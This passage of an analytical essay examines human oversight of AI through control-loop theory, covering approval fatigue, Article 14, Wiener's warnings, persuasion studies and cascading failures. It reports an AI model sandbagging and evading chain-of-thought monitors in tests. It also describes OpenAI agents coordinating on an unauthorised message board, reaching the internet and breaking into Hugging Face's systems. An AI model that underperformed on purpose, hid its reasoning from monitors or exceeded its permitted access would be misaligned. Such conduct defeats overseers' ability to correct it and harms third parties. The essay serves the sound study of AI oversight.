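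Sterz and colleagues count the ability to stay attentive as part of self-control. They say oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind can't help wandering. By that standard, a user reviewing her eightieth harmless request has lost some of her self-control, however conscientious she is.

Her intentions are mixed as well. She doesn't want a disaster, but she wants the delivery dates fixed by this evening, and every refusal takes time. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a manager who has to hire the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness. Mitchell and colleagues would assign the approval to someone who gains nothing from the result, but a developer working alone has no such person.

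According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible. If so, clicking "approve" is weak grounds for blaming a user who lacked both the information and the attention to refuse. People's sense of responsibility seems to follow a similar pattern. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a system involved in a drone crash. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

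Asking people for approval more often doesn't help, perhaps because they have too little time to check each request. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as learning where the AI was weak or concentrating on borderline cases. For a coding agent, this would mean asking for approval less often and explaining each time what the command would change and whether anyone could undo it.

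### Article 14 and its critics

The EU AI Act's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the official summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output and override it, and must be aware that they may rely on it too much. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

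These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under safety law, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. A coding agent that repairs an online shop is in neither group, so Article 14 would not normally govern its approval button, though it would normally cover an agent that sorts job applications, because that is an employment use.

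When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must verify critical decisions, with exceptions for some police and border work. If two of Anthropic's testers had looked at each command and their errors had been independent, they would have stopped about 25% of the dangerous ones. Their errors would probably not have been independent, and in Skitka's experiments a second crew member didn't reduce automation bias at all. A police officer comparing two faces has a different task and may do far better, but the number of approvers is a poor guide to how good the check is.

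Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues against relying on people to oversee algorithms. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do what the rules ask of them. Most of the research he reviewed suggests that they can't. Police in London, for example, judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk-scoring software, but typically in harmful ways, by detaining defendants it recommends for release. Explanations of how an algorithm works have not reliably helped people catch its mistakes, and have sometimes made them trust wrong advice more.

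Green's second objection is that if the human check doesn't work, a rule requiring it makes a faulty tool look acceptable. Officials adopt the tool with a false sense of security, and when it does harm, blame falls on the clerk or judge who made the final decision instead of on the officials who chose the tool. Green also finds a contradiction in policies that treat frequent overrides as a sign of healthy oversight. If people have to correct an algorithm that often, he argues, its owners should improve it or stop using it.

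Green would make agencies justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and let them use it only after public review and approval. This is closer to Article 14 than his criticism suggests. The article requires *effective* oversight, which Sterz and colleagues read as a minimum standard for the measures. They also cite studies in which people caught a machine's errors, and Green himself mentions child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes. Human oversight doesn't always fail, and when it does, the design may be at fault.

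Green's evidence also concerns a person judging a single decision at the moment the algorithm makes it, which is how he defines human oversight. Gaube and colleagues add slower layers of oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many decisions and compliance officers can order changes to the system. A clerk who sees one rejected applicant at a time can hardly detect that software rejects too many women, but someone with a year of results can. These layers avoid much of Green's first objection but don't fully answer his second, because a company could set them up on paper too.

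Whether Article 14 makes systems safer will depend on what regulators accept as proof of effective oversight. If they accept a screen with an approval button, Green will have been right. They could instead ask providers to plant errors in realistic work and report how many the overseers catch early and late in a shift. Anthropic did something close to this with its approval requests, then stopped relying on those requests by default.

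## Whether AI changes these loops or extends them

A developer approving her fiftieth harmless command is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers, who spent two hours watching a pointer. Designers of classifiers trade false alarms against misses, as designers of cockpit alerts did. If every problem with AI has an older counterpart like these, AI extends the old control loops, and engineers already know a good deal about making them safer. The opposing view is that AI changes the loops so much that the old remedies stop working.

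Defining "change" makes the dispute easier to judge. A difference between AI and older machines is one of *degree* if a known remedy still works when people apply more of it, and one of *kind* if no amount of that remedy works. For example, lorries need a longer amber light than cars, which is a difference of degree. A driver who can't see the lights needs a different signal, which is a difference of kind, because lengthening the amber wouldn't help her.

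### The case that AI extends them

The parts of the loop are the same as before. When a coding agent asks to run a command, its request is the signal, the developer's click is the action, and the test results are the return path.

The ways of sharing the work also fit the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised for undersea robots. In the version most researchers now use, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers her all the options at level 2, a few at level 3, and one at level 4. At level 5 it acts only if she approves, and at level 6 it acts unless she vetoes the action. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for her. At level 7 it always informs her afterwards, at level 8 it does so only if she asks, at level 9 only if its program calls for it, and at level 10 it ignores her.

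Google's traffic software and Claude Code both fit on the existing ten-level scale of automation. The traffic software, which proposes single changes to Boston's engineers, works at level 4. Claude Code works at level 5 when it asks before each command and at roughly level 7 in auto mode.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic new policies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they don't expect AI's effects to be small. They expect controlling AI to take up a growing share of people's jobs.

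Their main reason is that society adopts new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are costly. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of improvement because safety limited how much developers could expand each round of road tests. Slow adoption gives people time to find faults like the one in a hospital tool from the software company Epic, which was meant to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors having already detected the sepsis. Older alarms also missed events, gave false alerts and had badly placed sensors.

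*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike anything before it. That is correct, so slow adoption shows only that people will have time to respond. Even that is doubtful outside regulated fields. The share of Claude Code users who let some commands run without asking them first grew noticeably within weeks, whereas the alarm guideline EEMUA 191 appeared 20 years after Three Mile Island. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulators can and must step in where new high-stakes uses appear. They also present their forecast as the median outcome and say they do not know what comes after it.

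### Wiener's objection and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doubted in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people would respond to machines in time. He argued that even if people can in principle understand any machine they build, they may take longer to do so than the machine takes to finish its task, and their criticism would then come too late to matter. If a machine takes ten actions a second and its supervisor needs a minute to see that they are wrong, it has taken 600 actions before she objects.

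An off switch is not enough, because a supervisor without timely information doesn't know when to use it. Wiener compared such a supervisor to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He concluded that if people cannot intervene before the machine has finished, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

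Wiener described a delay in a control loop, like the one between a remote driver and her car, except that it comes from the time the supervisor takes to understand what is happening. Supervisory control, the usual remedy for a long delay, works only if the goal is right. In Wiener's example, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped production. The example doesn't require an intelligent machine, and Wiener thought the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work at very different speeds, whichever is faster.

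Wiener thought learning made the problem worse. A checkers program at IBM used its past games to adjust how it evaluated positions. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the man who had written it. Wiener argued that such techniques leave designers without a real understanding of how a machine reaches its conclusions.

Arthur Samuel, who had written it, replied in the same journal four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage, in which Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, has no will, and, apart from the odd malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* shows how a newspaper presented the message in 1960, under a headline about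 IBM's experts seeing no threat to "man's world".

This is a good answer to the fear that machines will rebel, but a poor one to the bottle factory example, where the factory has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's own program also shows that "put in" can cover results the programmer doesn't know in advance. He supplied a procedure for adjusting the weights, and he had to run it to find out which weights it would produce.

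Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, wrote that Wiener had developed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and that his fears had proved largely unjustified. Samuel was probably right about the computers of 1981, but few of them learned from experience, so their record is weak evidence about the machines that worried Wiener most. Wiener was also less fatalistic than Samuel's description suggests. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", a fault people can correct.

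Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, place the break in the twenty-first century, when systems began to derive their decisions from data. They argue that direct supervision of such systems is impossible because they act faster than people can react and are often too opaque to understand. Speed alone can't be the break, because a fuse also acts faster than anyone could, and nobody objects, since it can do only one thing and that thing is safe. If AI changes the loop, speed has to combine with some other feature. Four candidates are worth testing, but only the machine's report on itself has a strong claim to be a difference of kind.

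### Signals fitted to the reader

A chatbot can write a message for one reader and revise it after each reply. Older machines either give everyone the same signal, as a warning lamp does, or adapt it crudely, as when a driver-monitoring camera triggers a reminder because the driver has looked away. If AI systems could find the words that persuade a particular overseer, she might approve things she would otherwise refuse.

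The best evidence on how persuasive AI systems are comes from researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system, without being told which, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, done paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat on an unrelated topic did, and the AI systems moved them another 4.6 points. In the fourth experiment, professional fundraisers increased donations from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence per person, and an AI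 model increased them by 21.3 pence.

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it no longer had a lead over debaters who had since had extra coaching. The AI could still respond to everything a reader wrote, so its advantage doesn't seem to come from fitting the message to the reader.

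Persuasion instead rose with the number of checkable claims in a conversation, whether or not they were true, and readers could barely tell when a partner was making things up. The number of claims can't fully explain persuasion either, because the slowed AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, though the AI made about 12 claims per conversation and the debaters, by the paper's figures, fewer than five. The debaters may have been better at choosing claims that suited the reader.

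The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level the researchers could not distinguish from zero. This fading is reassuring for elections but helps little with approval requests, because a command runs as soon as someone approves it.

This evidence suggests that the difference is one of degree, since limiting length and speed removed it. However, the participants were judging public policy, not an agent's commands. To settle the question, researchers could give reviewers explanations of equal length and at the same pace, some generic and others tailored to what the AI system knows about each reviewer. If reviewers approved clearly more of the dangerous commands when given tailored explanations, limits on length and speed would no longer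 be enough.

### An open range of actions

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, another pioneer of cybernetics, published the *law of requisite variety* in 1956. It concerns how many different responses a controller needs. Suppose a boiler may run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees too hot, and the operator has a switch with two settings. One changes nothing and the other lowers the temperature by 3 degrees. The best she can do is leave the first three cases alone and use the switch for the other three, so the boiler ends up 0, 1 or 2 degrees too hot. In general,

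number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances / number of responses

Here that is 6 / 2 = 3. To get the boiler to exactly the right temperature every time, she needs six settings.

An approval button allows only two responses, but it can block any of the thousands of different commands an agent can issue. The formula assumes that under any one response, different disturbances still lead to different outcomes. Refusal breaks this assumption because every refused command has the same outcome, which is that it doesn't run. The law therefore limits the developer's ability to steer an agent with a button far more than her ability to stop it. She still has to recognise which commands to refuse, and stopping has to be safe, as it wasn't for the robotaxis at dark junctions.

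Recognising them is harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list an agent's possible sequences of actions before release, because agents are meant to work without step-by-step instructions. Tests therefore cannot cover them all, and testing long sequences thoroughly costs more than most companies that use agents can afford.

The possible arrangements of older plants were also too many to list. A refinery with 100 valves, each open or shut, has 2<sup>100</sup> possible arrangements, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. Engineers fitted interlocks, which prevent one valve from opening while another is open. These ruled out whole classes of dangerous arrangements, so nobody had to examine them one by one. Removing an AI agent's access to a live database likewise rules out a whole class of dangerous actions.

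A refinery has a fixed number of valves, but a coding agent can extend what it can do by writing or installing a program. Human programmers can do the same, and companies have long restricted what they may touch. As long as such restrictions are enforced from outside the agent, the difference is one of degree. The evidence so far suggests this is the case. Most of the errors Anthropic's classifier made were about what the user had permitted, so the harmful actions themselves were familiar.

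Engineers could test whether AI's open range of actions is a difference of kind by keeping a simple record. They would list every type of harmful action they know of, check a year later what share of incidents fell outside the list, then extend the list and repeat. If the share of unlisted incidents falls from year to year, the old method of listing harmful actions in advance is catching up. If it stays the same however long the list becomes, the difference is one of kind.

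### Machines that report on themselves

The upper levels of Sheridan's scale depend on whether the machine informs the person about what it has done, but none allows for a false report. Older machines did give false reports, as the valve lamp at Three Mile Island did, and some were designed to. In 2015 American regulators exposed software in Volkswagen's diesel cars that detected emissions tests and fully cleaned the exhaust only during them. In both cases an engineer could establish the truth by measuring at the valve or at the exhaust pipe of a car on the road.

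An AI agent reports on its work in words, either in a summary or in its *chain of thought*, which is the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on several ways these accounts mislead. The written reasoning may not reflect what caused an action, a report may conceal a failure, and an agent may misstate what a software tool returned.

Developers monitor a model's chain of thought to detect misbehaviour, and *monitorability* is how well that works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model GPT-6 Astra in September, states that monitorability has declined since the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The technical documentation calls the decrease "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include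 anything incriminating there. In tests that pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately perform badly without detection, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

Samuel would have pointed out that the testers had told the model to evade. OpenAI makes the same reservation and reports that Astra is otherwise better behaved. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor. But if those flags depended on reading the chain of thought, their number reflects both how the model behaved and how much the monitors could detect. If the monitors caught 80% of the older model's misbehaviour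 and only 40% of Astra's (invented figures), half as many flags would mean no improvement. The improvement may well be real, but a count of flags is weak evidence of it when the monitors have become less reliable.

Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, had already co-signed a paper in 2025 that described the chain of thought as a valuable but "fragile" means of oversight. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which can do more of their computation without writing anything down. The experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about competitors who might take the technique so far that nobody could read a model's reasoning. One of them,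 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

For an agent's actions, all this is a difference of degree, because the remedy is still direct measurement, as it was with the valve. A company can log the commands that actually ran instead of relying on the agent's summary. For the agent's reasons, the difference is one of kind, because there is not yet a working way to measure them directly. Adding more monitors that read the same text doesn't help if the text leaves the reason out. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

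The case isn't proven, because a model that hides its reasons when asked may never do so otherwise. Researchers could compare models' accounts with independent records from ordinary work, where nobody has asked for concealment, and vary whether there are any signs of monitoring. If the errors are random, the chain of thought is a poor sensor and extra checks will help. If they cluster where the truth would have led to a correction, or where monitoring seemed absent, the model's account depends on who is monitoring it. Volkswagen's software also behaved differently when it was being tested, but only because engineers had programmed it to.

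### Machines that answer machines

Machines have long received signals from other machines, as a furnace does from a thermostat. Even an AI model that reviews another model's commands does a job that simpler automatic checks have long done. Human control depends on how much the machines can do between themselves before a person finds out.

American stock prices collapsed on 6 May 2010, in what traders call the Flash Crash. According to the market regulators' joint report, high-frequency trading programs bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts of one stock-index future within 14 seconds during the collapse, mostly among themselves, and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. No person could have followed the trades. The exchange's software then stopped trading in that contract for five seconds, and after the pause prices steadied and soon began to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor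 cite the new circuit breakers that followed the crash as an example of institutions adapting to fast machines.

Those trading programs receive prices and quantities, whereas AI agents receive text, which may contain a new instruction or omit something important. Mitchell and colleagues warn that when one agent plans a job, others carry it out and another evaluates the result, critical information can disappear before a person sees any output. Some failures arise because one agent doesn't pass on information that another needs, or doesn't ask for information it needs itself, which also happens in human departments, though more slowly.

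Circuit breakers are also harder to design for agents. An exchange can stop trading when a price falls too far too fast, but engineers have no single measure of whether a group of agents is rewriting a company's software badly. They can count deletions, spending or messages, but each count will miss some kinds of trouble. A pause protects only the loop it interrupts. Some researchers fear *gradual disempowerment*, in which people lose influence over a society even though they could still stop any one machine.

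Within a single group of agents, the difference is still one of degree, because a pause gives the supervisor the time that Wiener thought she would lack. A company could measure whether it gives her enough time by stopping groups of agents at random moments and timing how long a person who knows the work needs to establish what they have done and what they were about to do. If she needs ten minutes for every hour of their work, she can keep up by stopping them regularly, but if she needs two hours, she falls further behind with each pause unless the agents are idle most of the day.

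## How control of a whole system is lost

Stopping a group of AI agents gives their supervisor time to catch up if the trouble is confined to that group. But most large systems contain many control loops that affect one another, and can fail even when every loop does what its designer intended.

People can lose control of a shared system even when their controls work and they respond sensibly to what they feel. This can happen with a two-dial electric blanket if someone swaps the leads, so that each sleeper's dial heats the other's half. One sleeper feels slightly cold and turns her dial up, which heats her partner's half. He turns his dial down, which cools her half, so she turns her dial up again. If each of them corrects half of the error they feel, the temperature difference between the two halves grows by 50% in every round, and a difference of one degree becomes about five degrees after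 four rounds.

People lose control of a whole system when the loops they operate, taken together, can no longer bring it back to a state they accept. If only one loop fails, another can often make up for it, as when a driver whose cruise control cuts out uses the pedal.

### Perrow and Leveson

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that such failures are practically inevitable in some systems. A system is *tightly coupled* if its steps follow each other so quickly and with so little slack that nobody can intervene. It is *interactively complex* if its parts affect each other in ways its operators cannot foresee. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody usually notices a problem in one department before it harms another. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow thought that complex systems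 need people on the spot who can improvise, that tightly coupled systems need people who obey central rules at once, and that no organisation can do both properly.

Todd La Porte and other researchers at Berkeley objected that some organisations do keep control of their systems. On the aircraft carriers they studied, officers ran routine work by rank, but when the pace rose, authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. This is good evidence that losing control is not inevitable. But a carrier has a large crew that practises constantly, which few companies would pay for.

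Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treats accidents as cases of inadequate control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she describes a hierarchy of control loops that runs from lawmakers and regulators through managers to operators and machines. People at each level set limits for the level below and need reports to know whether those limits hold. Everyone in the hierarchy acts on a mental picture of the system, and many accidents begin when that picture is wrong.

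Leveson's account can be made to fit almost any accident in hindsight, because an analyst can always name a limit that somebody should have enforced. It also gives no probabilities, so a manager who finds a hundred missing controls can't tell from it which to fix first.

### The blackout of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight American states and into Canada. Shortly after two that afternoon, an alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working. According to IT World Canada, the program gave operators visible and audible notice of events on their part of the grid. The operators received no warning that it had stopped, so they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Well over an hour passed before anyone in the control room realised that the program had failed.

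Meanwhile, three high-voltage lines short-circuited on trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim. When a line fails, its power moves at once to the remaining lines. Suppose four equal lines each carry 70% of their capacity. If one fails, the other three carry 93%, which they can sustain, but if a second fails, the last two carry 140%. They overheat and sag towards the trees, or protective relays disconnect them. Either way, their load moves to lines further away, so a relay that correctly protects its own line can overload another.

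Just after four o'clock, FirstEnergy lost its Sammis-Star line. According to EEPower, this closed the high-voltage path from the east into northern Ohio and put more load on the surrounding lines than they could sustain. The failure then spread across the region within minutes, too fast for operators to stop it by telephone.

People outside the control room had some of the missing information. *Line Failure Alarm System May be Cause of Blackout* (Shepard, 2003) reports at least three conversations that afternoon between FirstEnergy and the regional coordinators who monitored power flows. But the coordinators' computer model of the grid was out of service for much of the afternoon, so their information was incomplete too. Within three days, FirstEnergy announced that it had missed the line failures because its alarm system was not working.

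The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) locates the software error in four million lines of code, but adds that the official investigators mostly blamed FirstEnergy's poor communication, inadequate training and untrimmed trees. The North American Electric Reliability Council, which set the industry's standards, agreed. Its *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) names the decisions of people and organisations as causes and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as one.

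This is close to Leveson's view, and it led to a remedy at a higher level. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report* (2004) called first for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Perrow's account better explains why a local failure left almost no time to act once the cascade had begun.

### The flash crash of May 2010

In the flash crash, the trading programs were working, but they caused damage by reacting to one another. At 2:32 pm on 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), then worth about $4.1 billion. By 2:45, it had sold about 35,000 of them, according to the regulators' joint report, quoted in Mother Jones (2010).

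The fund manager's program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency programs traded the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume without adding buyers who wanted to keep them. The fund manager's program then sold more because the volume had risen.

Suppose each contract it sells leads to *k* contracts of trading in the same minute. Its sales in the next minute are then

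next sales = 0.09 × k × present sales

and they grow from minute to minute if *k* is above about 11. The real market was messier, since other investors were selling too and the program accounted for less than half of the net selling by long-term investors. But the calculation shows why volume was a poor signal to control the sale with, because the sale itself could raise it.

The exchange's five-second pause began at 2:45:28. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explains that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders. It overstates the pause's effect when it also credits it with restoring balance to the share markets that day. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a second crisis began at about 2:45, in which buyers disappeared from the markets for individual shares. Some trades went through at a penny.

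The pause did work for the contract itself. FOW reports that the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, while the market was rising. The exchange had interrupted the loop without removing the disturbance that set it off, and no one understood what had happened.

That understanding took much longer. The regulators published preliminary findings after 12 days, with six working hypotheses. Euromoney's *FX comment* called them "not very illuminating" and summarized them as a sudden shortage of buyers, followed by automatic sell orders triggered by falling prices. According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the final findings came on 30 September, nearly five months after a fall that had lasted minutes. Even those were incomplete, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including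 on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed is still disputed.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they coordinated through a shared message board that nobody had authorised. The people in charge didn't know that many small control loops had become one large one. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents were on the board between 7 and 13 July.

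From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one about every 12 seconds, according to The Decoder. A person who spent a minute on each would have needed more than seven working weeks to read them.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI staff to investigate one of their own tests. On 20 July they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, which showed that the two companies had been investigating different parts of the same incident.

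OpenAI identified its agents as the likely source nine days after the break-in began. About eight weeks before it did so, around 26 May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, responders traced another alert to a cybersecurity test, and the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. After a further alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' access, then resumed the tests on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the public internet again.

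Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Its staff saw parts of the problem, but the managers responsible for incidents did not know about the message board or how much it mattered. In Leveson's terms, a report did not reach the level where people could act on it.

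Fuller public accounts followed on 26 August. Wijk and colleagues based their independent account on a total of six days' work by three people at OpenAI's premises, so even that check covered only part of what the agents had done.

| | 2003 blackout | 2010 flash crash | 2026 Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the clock | Alarm program stops | Large sale begins | Break-in begins |
| Time until serious harm | About two hours | About 13 minutes | Less than two days |
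| First explanation | Three days, from FirstEnergy | 12 days, as hypotheses | Nine days, from OpenAI |
| Detailed official account | About seven and a half months | Nearly five months | About six and a half weeks |

In all three cases, the harm occurred before anyone had an explanation. A supervisor who waits to understand a fast, tightly coupled system before stopping it will usually act too late.

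### What it costs to stop

A *circuit breaker* stops a process automatically when a measured value crosses a limit, so nobody has to understand the problem first. The five-second pause in 2010 did almost no harm, but other breakers have done more. In January 2016, China's stock exchanges introduced one that paused trading for 15 minutes if the main index moved by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. Investors apparently rushed to sell before the breaker locked them in, adding to the fall it was meant to interrupt. The market closed early on two of the first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker.

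*Isolation* cuts one part of a system off from the rest. Investigators of the 2003 blackout concluded that cutting the supply to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed would probably have kept the failure local. Operators would have had to black out homes that still had power to prevent a disaster they could not foresee from their screens, and many people would have thought the cut unnecessary if it had worked.

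OpenAI used both isolation and a longer pause. On 20 July it blocked the test and cut the research environment's outgoing network connections, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. These measures delayed research and interrupted tests that measure how dangerous such models are, so a long halt would leave a developer knowing less about the next model. The shorter interruption of 5 to 7 July delayed research less, but it ended before the people in charge understood the problem. If nobody uses a pause to investigate, the same problem returns when the system restarts.

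Stopping a system is dangerous when it has no safe resting state. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6% of its full-power heat just after it shuts down, so its cooling pumps must keep running. A robotaxi that stops at a dark junction can block an ambulance, as happened in San Francisco. Most power plants need outside electricity to start up, which is one reason some customers waited days for power in 2003. An AI agent halted halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some of them in neither the old database nor the new one.

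Engineers therefore have to decide in advance what "stopped" means for each process, and test it. For the customer records, the agent could work on a copy and replace the original only at the end, so a supervisor could stop it at any point without losing anything. For an aircraft, the equivalent of stopping is a simpler mode in which the pilot can still fly.

### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way of losing control that may never trip a circuit breaker, because no measured value has to cross a limit. People lose control as they become less necessary, even if no AI system rebels or breaks out of a test.

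The argument starts from why economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People control these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems depend on them. Governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in armies, and even an autocrat has to keep enough of them cooperating. In the United States, household spending makes up around 70% of the economy and pay for labour around 60%, so firms need people both as workers and as customers.

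If AI does most of the work more cheaply, this dependence shrinks and deliberate control weakens. A strike has little force when software can replace the strikers, and a boycott has little when the boycotters have no income. In control terms, a return path is weakening. Suppose a government gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A policy that cuts wages by a tenth reduces its revenue by 6%, which ministers will notice. If wages supply only 5% of revenue, the same policy hurts citizens just as much but reduces revenue by only 0.5%, which ministers will hardly notice.

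People can keep their place in each loop while this happens. They still vote, and managers still sign off on the staff and suppliers that an AI system recommends. But Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human checks to lose business to firms that don't, so approvals become quicker and less thorough. The loops also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on influencing politics and public opinion, which weakens the institutions that might have slowed them down.

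Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in where the economy goes. In *absolute disempowerment*, they can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. The early stages could look like success because economic output would be growing fast, but output would be a poor measure of human influence.

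*Gradual Disempowerment* does not claim to show how to prevent this. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes the danger as building up through the effects of many AI systems rather than through a single defining event, and says much of the remedy depends on how society adopts AI and whether people's needs are met. Governments could at least track measures such as the share of income that goes to workers or the share of tax that comes from them. These would show a change in dependence on workers years before a crisis, though nobody has established a level at which to act.

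### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but he expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back. He thinks the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a social upheaval even before the technology arrives.

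Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but argue that people would find it hard to coordinate because pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in the others. They don't estimate how strong the resistance would be, although the outcome in a control loop depends on its strength. Jedlička is right that their path is less certain than it looks. But his alternative isn't especially comforting, because people can also lose a conflict.

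Narayanan and Kapoor argue that society adopts AI slowly and so has time to adjust. This argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment than against sudden disasters, because gradual disempowerment can happen slowly. The extra time helps only if institutions still have a reason to use it on people's behalf.

Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes, and many of them give citizens little say. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government depends somewhat less on its citizens. Norway still needs its people to work, however, so its example does not show whether those institutions would survive if the government did not need its citizens at all.

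### How likely is a loss of control?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term *loss of control* for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It gives no probability because experts disagree too widely. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention because they could be so severe. They disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how those systems will tend to behave, and what access people will give them.

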